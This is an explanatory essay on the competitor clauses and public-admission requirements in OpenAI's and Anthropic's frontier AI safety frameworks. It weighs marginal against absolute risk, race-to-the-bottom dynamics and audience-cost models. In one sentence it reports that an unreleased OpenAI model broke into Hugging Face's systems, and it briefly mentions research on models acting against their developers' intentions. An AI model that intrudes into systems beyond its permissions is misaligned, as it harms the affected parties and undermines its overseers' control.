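# Public acknowledgment requirements as a check on lowering frontier AI safeguards

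## Why a safety framework may allow weaker safeguards, and why the developer must say so

Some developers of advanced AI have written an acknowledgment requirement into their own safety policies. If a developer weakens the protections on its models because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protections, it must say so publicly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted such a requirement in April 2025. Since February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has promised a related admission about the overall risk of its models. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

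### Thresholds and safeguards

Safety frameworks are published documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which protections it then applies. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to a government-backed expert review, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of the frameworks' content consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, limiting who gets access, and guarding the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model free of the developer's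 controls.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical threshold. A model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices, people with only basic technical training, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These safeguards could include training the model to refuse weapons questions even when users try to trick it, monitoring to catch users who get through, and limiting fuller access to people OpenAI has reason to trust. An internal committee reviews whether the safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A higher threshold,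 "Critical", covers, for instance, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises to halt development at that threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

All this is expensive and frustrates some customers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, describes the work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had to build classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) into its production systems and keep them cheap to run. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and get the partners who serve its models on other platforms to run the same classifiers. A competitor that skips these steps saves money and frustrates fewer customers.

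### Absolute and marginal risk

How much good a safeguard does depends on whether one measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of severe harm that a model poses with its safeguards in place. Marginal risk is how much the model adds to the risk that other available models already pose.

A hypothetical case shows how much absolute and marginal risk can differ. Suppose eleven groups want to build a biological weapon. None can do it without a capable AI model, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of succeeding with one. Developer A has the only such model. If A releases it without safeguards, we should expect 0.11 attacks a year, or about one every nine years. If A's safeguards stop all eleven groups, we should expect none. Now developer B releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and ten of the eleven groups can get it. Expected attacks rise to 0.10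 a year even if A keeps its safeguards. If A drops them, the eleventh group gets help too, and expected attacks rise to 0.11. The absolute risk of A's model without safeguards is 0.11 throughout, because all eleven groups could use it, but its marginal risk has fallen from 0.11 to 0.01 because ten of them can already use B's.

Measuring risk against a baseline is ordinary practice, and often the best anyone can do, because catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that it is unusual to take a competitor's product as the baseline and use it to justify weaker safeguards. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may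 cut safety measures because a rival has killed more passengers. Yet they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's framework uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model counts as dangerous. How much protection a dangerous model needs can depend on other developers' current models, which change every few months.

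### The argument for a competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because of what another developer has done. The argument for having one is that when a rival releases a poorly protected model that is past the threshold, the world's baseline risk rises, and no safeguard on anyone else's model can bring it back down. One developer's restraint then prevents less harm than it did (0.01 attacks a year in the example, down from 0.11), but it burdens that developer at least as much as before.

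A developer that slows down alone can also lose influence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped devise these frameworks, raised this problem at the outset. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, and that some companies close behind the frontier would treat another's pause as an opportunity.

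The third step contains two claims that need separate support. One is that the safeguards now prevent less harm, which follows arithmetically if three conditions hold. Williams and colleagues doubt that they often do. First, the developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable as it looks and that its protections are weaker, but companies keep much of this information confidential. Second, the harm must not grow with the number of users. This may be roughly true of harm from a few determined weapon-builders, who will go to whichever model helps them, but it is unlikely to be true of accidental harms such as dangerous health advice, where every additional user of an unprotected model is another person at risk. Third, the two models must be no more dangerous together than apart, although someone could combine models with slightly different strengths. If any of these conditions fails,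 the true marginal risk is higher than the developer's estimate.

The claim about influence is harder to check, because it assumes that the developer would use its position better than whoever replaced it, and most developers presumably believe this of themselves. The claim is also much stronger for some safeguards than for others. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it reported that it had managed its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse alone and at reasonable cost. The difficulty was with stronger safeguards. The company cites a judgment by the research organisation RAND that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Fear of falling behind is therefore a fair reason for a developer not to promise such security, but a poor reason to switch off a filter that it already runs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and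 Freund accept that no single company can solve the problem, and conclude that a company which believes this ought to press harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

### The race to the bottom

The standard worry is that such a clause spreads the weakness it responds to. When OpenAI published its version in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out that clause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a race to the bottom works. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's. The others match the cut to keep their place. All of them end up spending less on safety than they would have liked, and their relative positions hardly change.

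Safeguards could start to weaken across the industry before any developer has acted recklessly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper on how companies should set acceptable levels of risk, considers what would happen if developers counted the risk they expect from competitors' future models as part of the baseline. Each developer might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

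Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden collapse, in which one defector prompts many companies to lower their safeguards at once, from a gradual one made up of steps too small to notice. To extend the numerical example to the gradual kind, suppose that after A drops its safeguards, ten more developers do the same, and each one's model reaches one further group that no earlier model had reached. Expected attacks nearly double, from 0.11 to 0.21 a year, yet each developer could truthfully report that it added only 0.01. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls this "risk creep". The report weighs it against the drawback of a fixed standard, which could put developers who keep to it at a disadvantage when others do not.

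There is some evidence that people in a race behave as feared. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to what their opponent had done in earlier rounds. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the choices. The participants were individuals in a stylised game, with no board, regulator or reputation to protect, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which whether two firms keep racing depends on their shared risk of disaster. They race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Holding back is harder to sustain if the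 firms can hide their capabilities from each other, so in this model what developers disclose to one another affects whether they race at all.

### What the admission is for

The 2023 post in which METR proposed the flexibility also says that a developer that keeps scaling up because others will not stop should tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that it is using the exception and that its scaling "is no longer safe". OpenAI's clause, published a year and a half later, requires the company to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, among other conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) commits the company to acknowledge when it believes its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. Developer A in the example would have to acknowledge the 0.11 as well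 as the 0.01.

The people who designed these admissions intended them partly to restrain developers. METR expected developers to keep working on their protections to avoid "having to explicitly move forward with dangerous AI". Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, recalls that the frameworks were supposed to work largely through embarrassment, because a company that had publicly named a standard would try hard not to be seen missing it.

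METR also wanted the developer to warn governments that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, while working with the authorities on limits that would bind every developer. Anthropic hopes that publicising the gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the whole industry will raise public awareness and lead to better policy. OpenAI's clause includes no reason for the acknowledgment.

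The requirement's two aims, restraint and warning, are in tension because it succeeds as a restraint when no developer has to make the announcement, but warns people only when one does. The more an admission would hurt a developer, the more the developer gains from weakening its safeguards quietly or concluding that its model never crossed the threshold.

The main texts, in order:

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with a narrow exception for an extreme emergency.
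- October 2024: Anthropic's version 2.0 widens the exception into a general competitor clause.
- April 2025: OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework introduces a competitor clause with an acknowledgment requirement.
- February 2026: Anthropic's version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and introduces Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the risks of its models.

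Anthropic wrote in February 2026, and repeated in July, that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. The value of an acknowledgment requirement therefore rests mostly on predictions about whether having to admit the change publicly would deter a developer from lowering its safeguards for commercial advantage and citing a competitor as the reason, and whether governments would treat the admission as a warning. Karnofsky now expects that nobody would react in a political climate like that of early 2026. Outsiders would also need some way to check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as the developer claims, how far the safeguards have fallen, and whether a developer that has announced nothing has changed nothing.

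## What developers have promised to say

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to disclose different things. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards because of a rival, it has promised to announce the change, but not to describe the remaining danger. Anthropic has promised since 2024 to acknowledge the danger, and it handles changes to its safeguards under a separate, slower rule.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

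The clause is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. Its trigger is that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in an area the framework tracks, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

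- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The framework's change log describes the clause as a response to a rival that releases a dangerous system, but section 4.3 also covers a rival that has only developed one. A model that stays on a rival's own computers does little for outside weapon-builders unless someone steals it, so it would be a poor reason to weaken ChatGPT's filters. It is a better reason to weaken safeguards on AI research, where much of the danger arises inside the company. OpenAI does not explain how it would rigorously confirm that an unreleased system exists, and it does not promise an outside check.

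The condition about overall risk could be demanding or nearly empty, depending on who can get the rival's model. In the earlier numerical example, ten of eleven groups could get developer B's unprotected model, and developer A raised expected attacks from 0.10 to 0.11 a year by dropping its safeguards. It is unclear whether that 10% increase would be "meaningful", because OpenAI gives no figure and makes the assessment itself. If only five of the groups could get B's model, A would more than double expected attacks, from 0.05 to 0.11 a year, and no honest assessor could deny that this increase is meaningful.

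OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. The rule helps prevent one version of that race, because a developer that follows it always keeps stronger protections than the rival it cites and so cannot become the new worst case for others to cite. But the minimum the rule requires depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse weapons questions, runs a classifier over every conversation, has staff review suspicious accounts, and checks the identity of users who want fuller access. If the rival has no safeguards, the developer could drop everything except the refusal training and still be "more protective". Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that.

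Fortune read the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The wording supports this reading, since section 4.3 makes no exception for Critical systems. It is less clear whether the clause affects OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, because a halt is arguably not a "level of safeguards" that OpenAI can lower.

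### What the announcement can leave out

OpenAI promises to "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". The present tense suggests an announcement at about the time of the change, but the promise sets no deadline. OpenAI would not have to name the rival or the model, list the safeguards it had weakened, or estimate the risk. One sentence in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a model's release, would satisfy the requirement.

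The duty to share information covers only the claim that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI does not promise evidence that the rival's model has passed the threshold or that overall risk has hardly changed, and a company using the clause opportunistically would be most tempted to stretch those two claims. OpenAI also does not say who would receive the information, so a private briefing for a government testing body would arguably be enough. The acknowledgment itself must be public, but the clause does not require OpenAI to notify any government directly.

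An adjustment has no expiry date, and OpenAI does not promise to return to its old level of safeguards if the rival later adds protections or withdraws its model. It does promise to "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, which on a natural reading means that when the rival's safeguards improve, OpenAI must raise its own, though only enough to stay just above them. The company would not have to announce that change, so the public might never learn whether an adjustment was still in effect.

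Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, makes recommendations, but Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision, but the CEO does not need the board's approval before using the competitor clause. The CEO therefore decides whether the clause's trigger has occurred, despite being under the most commercial pressure to find that it has.

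Employees are a partial check. They can request a summary of a model's test results and the committee's recommendation, though OpenAI may limit the summary if the information is highly sensitive. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework internally. An executive who made up a threat from a competitor would have to expect that some employees might realize it was false.

### Weaker safeguards without an announcement

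Section 4.2, just before the competitor clause, gives OpenAI another way to take rivals into account. Before a launch, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It weighs the model's capabilities, the ways someone could use it to cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate the baseline, it reviews other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

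This procedure is much less demanding. The group does not have to rigorously confirm anything, OpenAI does not have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and OpenAI has no specific duty to announce that a rival's model affected the outcome.

Nothing in OpenAI's framework forbids the committee from accepting weaker safeguards when rivals have made the baseline worse. The change log suggests that it may do so, since it describes the whole approach as a focus on marginal risk in the context of other available systems. On a more charitable reading, the competitor clause is the more specific rule, so perhaps any lowering that rests on a rival's conduct has to go through it, and section 4.2 only makes sure the committee knows what else is on the market. OpenAI also does not state whether a high baseline should make the committee more or less cautious, and a world that already contains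 an unprotected model might call for more caution.

The gap is widest for new models. An adjustment implies an earlier level, but OpenAI selects safeguards separately for each deployment. It calls its list of protections against misuse illustrative and says it should not be treated as a checklist, though it does say it will require its security practices for High models. Suppose OpenAI's current model has a filter that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and the next model launches with one that stops 80, because a rival's model stops none. OpenAI could say that it had judged 80 sufficient for the new model and had not adjusted anything.

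The public might learn of lowered safeguards anyway through the disclosures OpenAI promises for major deployments. In section 5.2 of its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive. For models past the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. When it announced the framework, OpenAI said it would publish these findings with each frontier release.

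This promise is quite useful. If a rival's model tipped the decision, an honest account of the reasoning would mention the rival, and a reader who compared the documents for two successive models might notice that a filter had become weaker. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety, and the decisive context it promises is about the model, which may not include a competitor's conduct. The promise also applies to major deployments, so OpenAI could relax a filter on a model already in use without necessarily publishing anything. The framework requires a new internal review when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the old safeguards report inapplicable, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the result of every such review.

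If OpenAI wanted to avoid the announcement, it would therefore have good reason to describe its decision as an ordinary finding under section 4.2. A careful reader might still infer what had happened, but OpenAI would not have had to say so.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI is rewriting the document that contains these provisions, a change it announced on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI intends the new framework to bring together monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment. It gave no date and did not mention the competitor clause. Axios' *OpenAI to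 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the rewrite was under way by then.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and still linked to that framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Section 4.3 therefore seems unchanged.

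OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but one seems to have reached that level first. Whether the clause could let OpenAI loosen a halt on development after a rival's release is now a less hypothetical question.

The old text also lacks some of OpenAI's newest protections. In August OpenAI described a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company might want to drop a system that uses this much computing power if a rival does not run one. The acknowledgment requirement covers safeguards that OpenAI "requires" in a capability area, and it is uncertain whether a practice described only in a blog post counts. If it does not, OpenAI could drop the monitoring and cite a rival in private, and section 4.3 would not require a public announcement.

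### Anthropic's promises before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The example also assumed that AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would present the case publicly "to the extent possible".

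That is a promise to give reasons, which OpenAI's clause lacks. The qualification could void most of that promise, since much of the evidence about a rogue state's AI programme would probably be secret. But Anthropic would have found it difficult to use the clause opportunistically, because a commercial rival with a careless product would not have counted as a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to persuade officials before it acted.

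Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, extended the grounds for lowering safeguards to include the actions of ordinary competitors. Under a footnote still present in version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards, the protections attached to each capability threshold, if another frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic's change log records no change to this footnote in either of the 2025 revisions.

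Anthropic would have had to admit that AI, including Claude, was dangerous, but the footnote did not expressly require it to add that it had just lowered its safeguards. Such an admission can harm a company badly or hardly at all, depending on the wording. If Anthropic said that its model now posed a serious risk of mass casualties and explained why it was selling the model, that would be front-page news. But its executives already warn in public about catastrophic risks from AI, and another general warning, with a line conceding that Claude contributes, could go unnoticed. The footnote did not specify which kind of admission would count.

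It was also looser than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic did not commit to confirming the rival's conduct rigorously, staying above the rival's level of protection, or sharing evidence for the comparison. But Anthropic did name a government it would have to lobby, while OpenAI's clause includes no promise to lobby.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has had no competitor clause of this kind. It no longer promises to implement alone all the protections it thinks the industry needs, so it needs no exception. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as the latest version on 2 December. The admissions now belong in the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

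Beyond the general promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk, a more detailed duty arises when two things are both true. Anthropic must have determined that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it must be relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The Risk Report then has to cover:

- what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models, and their protections, compare with those of relevant competitors;
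- how the comparison entered into its assessment of risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or of developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

Readers could dispute the reasoning in such a report step by step, which they could not do if OpenAI merely announced that it had made an adjustment. The weakness is in the condition that triggers the analysis. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is moderate, it does not have to analyze its competitors, even if its reasoning relies heavily on them.

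Anthropic also has an approval rule for marginal-risk arguments. Ordinarily, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the board. When marginal risk plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. People who do not run the business day to day must therefore consider the argument. OpenAI's board may intervene in a comparable decision, but the CEO does not have to seek its approval.

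Anthropic does not define "a major role" or say who decides whether marginal risk has played one. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer will probably decide, since they handle the report first. Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to the release of each model, so a decision could take effect months before the report defending it reached the board and the trust for approval.

For ordinary changes to safeguards, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report, or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A report may leave out events from the 30 days before its publication. If Anthropic weakened a filter at the start of that period, the public might not read about it until the next report, about seven months later.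 Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when it weakens the safeguards on an existing one.

Anthropic may redact a report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were badly misleading. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that meets Anthropic's definition of being able to automate AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases.

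A public admission could also go unnoticed in a long report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than sixty pages to the first danger it examines, models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic has not promised to put an acknowledgment of absolute risk in the summary or to announce it separately.

Disclosure comes faster when a developer amends the policy itself. Anthropic promises to publish every new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. OpenAI issued a change log with its April 2025 framework but did not promise there to publish later amendments.

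The policy's appendix on competitors contains promises that work the opposite way, making Anthropic stricter when its rivals are behind or careful. For example, if Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore release Anthropic from the delay, much as a competitor clause would, and the appendix does not require Anthropic to announce that this has happened.

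Williams and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also let comparisons with other developers' models influence their decisions, but none of the three is known to have promised a public acknowledgment like OpenAI's. The same is true of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Google DeepMind came closest in its 2025 framework, stating that it aimed to inform government authorities if one of its models posed an unmitigated material risk to public safety.

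### One release under each text

Suppose that on 1 March a rival publishes the weights of a model with High biological capability. Anyone can download it, remove its refusals and run it privately, and the rival cannot recall it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a similarly capable model with a filter that blocks some harmless questions from biologists. Each company wants to relax its filter on 1 April. The table shows what would happen under each text if the company obeyed it.

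| Text | Could the company relax the filter? | What the public would learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Yes, if it confirms the rival's capability and meets the conditions | That OpenAI has adjusted its biological safeguards | No deadline, but probably around 1 April |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Yes, most easily for a new model | Test results, safeguards and reasons for the launch; perhaps the rival's part in them | When the new model launches |
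| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Probably not, since this is no extreme emergency | Nothing, because nothing changes | Does not arise |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Yes, if the release poses a serious risk to the world | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's models | No deadline |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not under its stated plan, but it may report a deviation | The change and its effect on risk; possibly the comparison with the rival | In a later Risk Report |

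OpenAI's clause is unusually easy to use when a rival releases a model with open weights. OpenAI can download the model and test it, so confirming the trigger requires no inside information and at most weeks of laboratory work. Users can remove whatever protections the rival built in, so almost any filter OpenAI kept would be more protective. The dispute would be about overall risk, which depends on how many of the people who might misuse ChatGPT have the skill and hardware to run the rival's model instead.

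Anthropic's position under version 3.4 is less clear. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections at this threshold, and it expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do. Relaxing the filter in a way that weakened protection would depart from that plan. But Anthropic describes the plan as a summary of commitments it has made elsewhere, and the rule on Risk Reports lets it deviate from its described practices if it reports the deviation. If it amended the policy first, the public would see the new text by 1 April. If it treated the change as a deviation, the public could wait much longer to learn of it. For example, if its spring Risk Report came out on 15 April and covered events up to 31 March, the next one would be due by 15 October, six and a half months after the filter changed.

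## How having to admit a change could deter opportunistic use

An acknowledgment requirement can deter executives who want to weaken a safeguard only if they expect people to react badly to the announcement, and expect that reaction to hurt the developer more than the weaker safeguard would help it. This is because the requirement imposes no fine and gives nobody the power to stop the developer.

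### Who could punish an admission

Suppose a developer's filter for questions about biological weapons blocks so many harmless requests that some customers are leaving for a rival. The executives estimate what they would gain by relaxing the filter and what they would lose by publicly admitting the change.

Employees may be the most immediate threat to a company that admits lowering a safeguard. They can object, resign or talk to reporters, and good AI researchers are hard to replace. Regulators could open an investigation, and legislators could cite the admission in arguing for stricter laws. Investors might worry about either, but they would also like the extra revenue. Customers could approve or object, since the change would please those whose harmless requests the safeguard had blocked. Most of these groups would hear the news from the press, which can't impose a penalty of its own.

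The best direct evidence that having to explain a change restrains people comes from inside Anthropic. The company published a report explaining why it believed its protections against chemical and biological misuse met its own standard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that when staff later wanted to alter a filter or exempt a customer from it, people often pointed out that they would "have to explain why" in the next update of the report. This discouraged changes that increased risk but did not rule them out. The evidence is one employee's account of everyday decisions at a company that recruits people who worry about AI. Karnofsky thinks that safety frameworks get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, so the same requirement might have little effect elsewhere.

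The reaction outside a company is harder to predict. When OpenAI adopted its competitor clause, Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone". The article quoted researchers and campaigners but no customers or investors, whose displeasure would hurt OpenAI more. The people quoted were also reacting to a clause that OpenAI had only just written. News that it had actually weakened the protections on a dangerous model would presumably draw a stronger reaction.

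### Audience costs

Political scientists call a penalty of this kind an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down in public loses support at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has lasted. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and the other side can use this to judge which threats to believe.

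For AI, the safety framework corresponds to the leader's public stand, and lowering the safeguards to backing down. A developer that has advertised its caution for years has a lot to lose by lowering its safeguards, while one whose staff and customers never expected caution has very little. An acknowledgment requirement would then restrain careful companies more than careless ones, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

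The size of audience costs is uncertain even in international politics. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes an ongoing dispute over whether they exist and how to detect them. They are hard to detect partly because leaders who expect to be punished for backing down avoid doing it, so researchers seldom observe the punishment. Competitor clauses will pose the same problem. If no developer ever announces that it is using one, the prospect of embarrassment may have deterred them, but it is also possible that no rival gave them cause to use one, or that they found quieter ways to lower their safeguards.

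Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) summarises research finding that people judge a leader more by apparent competence than by how well the leader protects the nation's reputation. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated audience costs. If a developer's audience thinks the same way, it will forgive a broken promise when breaking it seems sensible. The deterrent would then be weaker on average but more selective, because a developer could admit a change with little backlash only if it had a good reason. But the audience would need to know the reason, and OpenAI has not promised to publish one.

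### How costly an escape clause should be

Trade agreements have long contained escape clauses, which let a government suspend a concession, for example by raising a tariff, without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, work out how heavy the penalty for using one should be.

The model has two governments that trade with each other over many periods. Both do better if both keep trade barriers low than if both raise them, but each would do best by raising its own barriers while the other keeps its barriers low. In every period, an unpredictable event changes how hard domestic firms press for protection, and so how much the government would gain by giving in. The government then has three options. It can keep its barriers low. It can use the escape clause, pay a cost k, and go back to cooperating in the next period.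 Or it can break the agreement without paying, after which the other government never cooperates again.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, if using the escape clause costs very little, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little. If using it costs a government more than leaving the agreement for good, nobody uses it, and the agreement collapses the first time a government comes under severe pressure. Governments that negotiate the cost in advance will therefore choose a moderate one. Rosendorff and Milner think trade negotiators learned this from experience, after world trade rules made the escape clause so costly that governments protected their industries in less costly ways. Negotiators later reduced the clause's cost so that governments would return to it.

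A public acknowledgment resembles the penalty in this model in that no authority has to collect it. The government penalises itself publicly, and an international body only has to report whether it has done so.

There are also several differences, and most of them make the acknowledgment weaker:

- The governments fix k when they sign. Nobody fixes the cost of an admission, which depends on the news that week and on who happens to care.
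- Under the older trade rules, a government that used the clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. A developer's embarrassment compensates nobody.
- A government pays k again in every period in which it uses the clause. OpenAI's clause requires one acknowledgment for an adjustment that never expires. If a weaker filter earns $5 million a month and the announcement costs $50 million once, the developer breaks even after ten months.
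- The governments in the model can see when the other side cheats. A developer can often weaken a safeguard without anyone outside noticing.

### Declaring, concealing or holding back

The possibility of cheating unnoticed changes the result enough to be worth adding to the model. Suppose a developer would gain g by lowering its safeguards. Announcing the change would cost it k. If it says nothing, there is a probability p that people find out, in which case it pays a penalty F, which includes the damage from having hidden the change. Its expected payoffs are:

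- 0 if it keeps its safeguards;
- g − k if it lowers them and declares the change;
- g − pF if it lowers them and conceals the change.

The table gives four invented cases, in millions of dollars, with F at 100 throughout. The developer is assumed to care only about money.

| Situation | g | k | p | Payoff from declaring | Payoff from concealing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is unlikely | 30 | 50 | 0.2 | −20 | 10 | Conceal |
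| Discovery is likely | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | −20 | −30 | Keep safeguards |
| The gain is large | 70 | 50 | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | Declare |
| Admission is cheap | 30 | 15 | 0.6 | 15 | −30 | Declare |

An acknowledgment requirement deters a developer from lowering its safeguards only if concealing the change is also risky. A developer that gains g from lowering them can admit the change and lose k, or conceal it and lose F if discovered, which happens with probability p. If g is 30, k is 50, F is 100 and p is 0.2, the expected loss from concealment is only 20, so the developer lowers its safeguards and conceals the change. Raising k to 500 would not alter that decision, but raising p above 0.3 would, because the expected loss from concealment would then exceed the gain. In general, the developer lowers its safeguards whenever g is larger than the smaller of k and pF.

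The expected penalty for concealment, pF, plays the same role as K in the trade model. It is 60 when p is 0.6. If the penalty for admitting a change were higher than that, a developer with 70 to gain would hide the change instead of declaring it. Campaigners who want admissions to hurt more should therefore also want concealment to be more likely to be discovered.

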